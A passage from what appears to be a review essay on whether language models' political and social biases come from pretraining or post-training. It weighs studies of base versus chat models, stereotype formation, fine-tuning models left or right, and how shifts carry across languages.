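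Seven families are too few to establish such a pattern by counting how many shifted each way. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, there would be a one-in-eight chance of at least six of the seven going the same way, whether toward the maker or away from it. A test that also uses the sizes of the shifts gives about a 3% probability of a result this strong by chance. Mistral's figures are also fragile, because its base version gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%.

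GLM's base version had much stronger preferences among the countries than the other six bases, and post-training weakened them, while it strengthened them in every other family. Bladon and Bent suspect that the published "base" had already been trained on text resembling post-training data, but they could not check. They exclude GLM from their claim that base models are nearly neutral, yet count its shift among the six. Without GLM, the count would be five of six, and a result at least that extreme would occur by chance about one time in five.

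"Nearly neutral" also understates the lean of the remaining base models. All six leaned against China, and the strongest lean, −0.73, was equivalent to choosing China 33% of the time.

The base models' answers in Chinese are stronger evidence that pretraining data contributes to the lean than the paper's title suggests. All seven base models became more favourable to China when Bladon and Bent switched from English to Chinese, by between 0.06 and 0.81. The chat versions shifted more on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The shift therefore seems to begin before post-training, which fits Waight and colleagues' conclusion that Chinese web text carries the government's views. Part of the shift may come from the test itself, because Bladon and Bent had Claude translate the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency.

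Even if post-training created Qwen's preference for China, it may not have created the left lean of chatbots. Favouritism toward a country varies by company, which suggests that it comes from something the companies do differently, but nearly all of their chatbots lean left, including the Chinese ones. A government may also press a company to make its chatbot take the national side on Taiwan or a border dispute without caring what the chatbot says about childcare or minority rights.

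### What a neutral base model may contain

Base models answer questions badly, so a neutral score can mean that the test missed a preference. Bladon and Bent acknowledge this and cannot tell whether post-training installed the preferences or made existing ones visible to their test.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) presents a way to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, but it tests cognitive biases, not political opinion. Cognitive biases are systematic errors of judgment, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

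The researchers trained two base models, OLMo and Google's T5, on each of two collections of post-training examples, Tulu 2 and Flan, which made four kinds of model. They repeated each training run three times to account for chance. If post-training data caused the biases, models trained on the same collection should have had similar biases. If the base mattered more, models with the same base should have been more alike.

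Across 32 biases, models built on the same base model resembled each other more than models given the same post-training data did. On a measure of how well a grouping fits, where 1 is perfect and 0 means that the groups overlap, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by post-training data scored 0.028. The groups were loose, but grouping by base model was the only one that fit better than chance. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on shared datasets showed the same pattern.

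Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, shows why a base model's neutral score can be misleading.

| Belief bias on valid arguments | Base model | After its original post-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.04 | −0.32 |
| T5 | −0.03 | 0.50 |

Both base models scored close to zero, but when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the post-training data, most of the OLMo models still scored negative and most of the T5 models positive. The two bases must have differed in some way that the test could not detect until after post-training, so it would have been wrong to conclude from their near-zero scores that they were neutral and that post-training caused the difference. A base model could have a hidden political lean in the same way, although this experiment does not show that any does.

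The experiment shows that the base model matters, but not that its training text is the reason, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and internal design. The post-training used only examples to imitate. It did not include judged replies or reinforcement learning, and those later steps may affect opinions more than they affect reasoning errors.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tracked social stereotypes through more than 780 saved versions of models, from the start of pretraining to the finished chat model. They too did not measure political opinion. Their main tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. These tests work on base models because they don't require following instructions, so they avoid the main weakness of the surveys.

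In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the preference for stereotypes appeared in the first 6.82% of pretraining, while the model was still acquiring basic language skills, and then stayed fairly stable. The model also tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when the stereotype's words appeared together more often in the training corpus. Post-training changed the preferences only modestly. For example, the preference for stereotypes about occupations became 14% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9% weaker in Llama 3.2.

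Yahia and colleagues also disrupted the part of a chat model's internal activity that represented the group in the sentence, which weakened the stereotype. They then replaced the disrupted activity with activity copied from the base version. This restored the stereotype about as well as the chat model's own activity did, so the two versions seem to represent these stereotypes in much the same way.

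A stereotype is closer to a word association than to a policy stance, and a model might well learn stereotypes long before it learns policy stances. Sentence probabilities also don't measure how post-training changes a chatbot's behaviour. A chat model may still assign a higher probability to the sentence about lazy Italians while refusing to call Italians lazy when a user asks. Yahia and colleagues could therefore find little change in a model whose survey answers had changed a great deal.

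These differences can reconcile many of the conflicting results. Tests that require an answer tend to show that base models are neutral and chat models are partisan, while tests based on sentence probabilities show preferences that form early and last. Post-training may bring out a lean that pretraining left in the model, as it apparently did with belief bias in OLMo and T5. It may also suppress a lean, as it does when a model learns to decline political questions. A difference between the base and chat models is therefore consistent with post-training revealing, suppressing or creating a lean.

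The two stages can also overlap. Itzhak and colleagues used Flan, a dataset of instructions and answers, for post-training, but Ceron and colleagues report that it was part of OLMo 2's pretraining corpus. Finding a lean in a base model trained on such data would not prove that web pages had caused it.

### Changing a model's politics by post-training alone

Some researchers describe post-training as a minor influence, but the sources they cite give little support for this. Ceron and colleagues cite two papers for the view that post-training mainly refines a model, but neither is about political opinions. One found that 1,000 good examples were enough to bring out a base model's abilities, and the other is about safety training.

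They also write that researchers have changed political lean "slightly" and cite three studies. One is by Feng and colleagues, who produced small shifts through further next-word training. Another, *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024), was instead meant to let one model express many parties' views. The researchers used about 100,000 comments that candidates for the Swiss parliament had written for the voting advice application Smartvote, and trained the model to write comments that fitted a given candidate's details. The shifts of 1.0 to 3.4 points between base and chat models measure the effect of ordinary post-training more directly, and most of them are large.

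Deliberate post-training can also move a model to the right. *PoliTune* (2024) did this with Mistral 7B, using pairs of replies. For each reply in the right-leaning dataset, a language model wrote an alternative that fitted the Democratic Party's views, so that Mistral could learn from the contrast. After training, Mistral had moved to the right both in GPT-4's ratings of its replies and on the Political Compass test.

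Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, asked whether such a change carries over from one language to another. They first gave the 239 European statements to 15 chat models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Six models answered consistently enough to analyse, and their positions hardly varied with the language. The main exception was environmental protection, which the models supported somewhat more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

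That similarity could mean that a model has one set of stances for all five languages, or separate sets that happen to match. To find out, the researchers took 10,000 sentences from English-language party manifestos, half left-wing and half right-wing, and asked Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Phi-3.5 whether they agreed with each one. The researchers trained one copy of each model to prefer the left-wing answer and another to prefer the right-wing answer, using only English.

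The copies moved in the intended direction on most policy issues, and by similar amounts in all five languages. The right-wing training had the larger effect, which Weeber and colleagues attribute to the models having started on the left. The only significant difference between languages was on the welfare state, in the right-wing copy of Llama. A developer who trains a chatbot mostly on English judgments may therefore change its politics for German and Italian users as well.

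The models shifted less when they wrote freely. When asked for opinionated summaries on subjects such as privatisation, nearly all the copies still wrote text that leaned left, though the right-wing copies leaned the least. The training had used the same agree-or-disagree format as the main test, so the larger shift on that test may partly come from the models learning how to answer that kind of question.

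Carry-over between five Western European languages may not extend to languages whose web text differs more. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty to 17 chat models in Chinese and English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, did most of the scoring, and a reply passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government. Ko counts 15 models as inconsistent between the languages, but the paper's results show that at least four scored the same in both. Several Western models gave answers closer to Beijing's position in Chinese, as the findings of Waight and colleagues would predict, but three Chinese companies' models were closer to it in English. DeepSeek Chat passed five of the ten questions in Chinese and only one in English. Ko suspects deliberate propaganda aimed at foreign readers, but a handful of questions cannot establish that.
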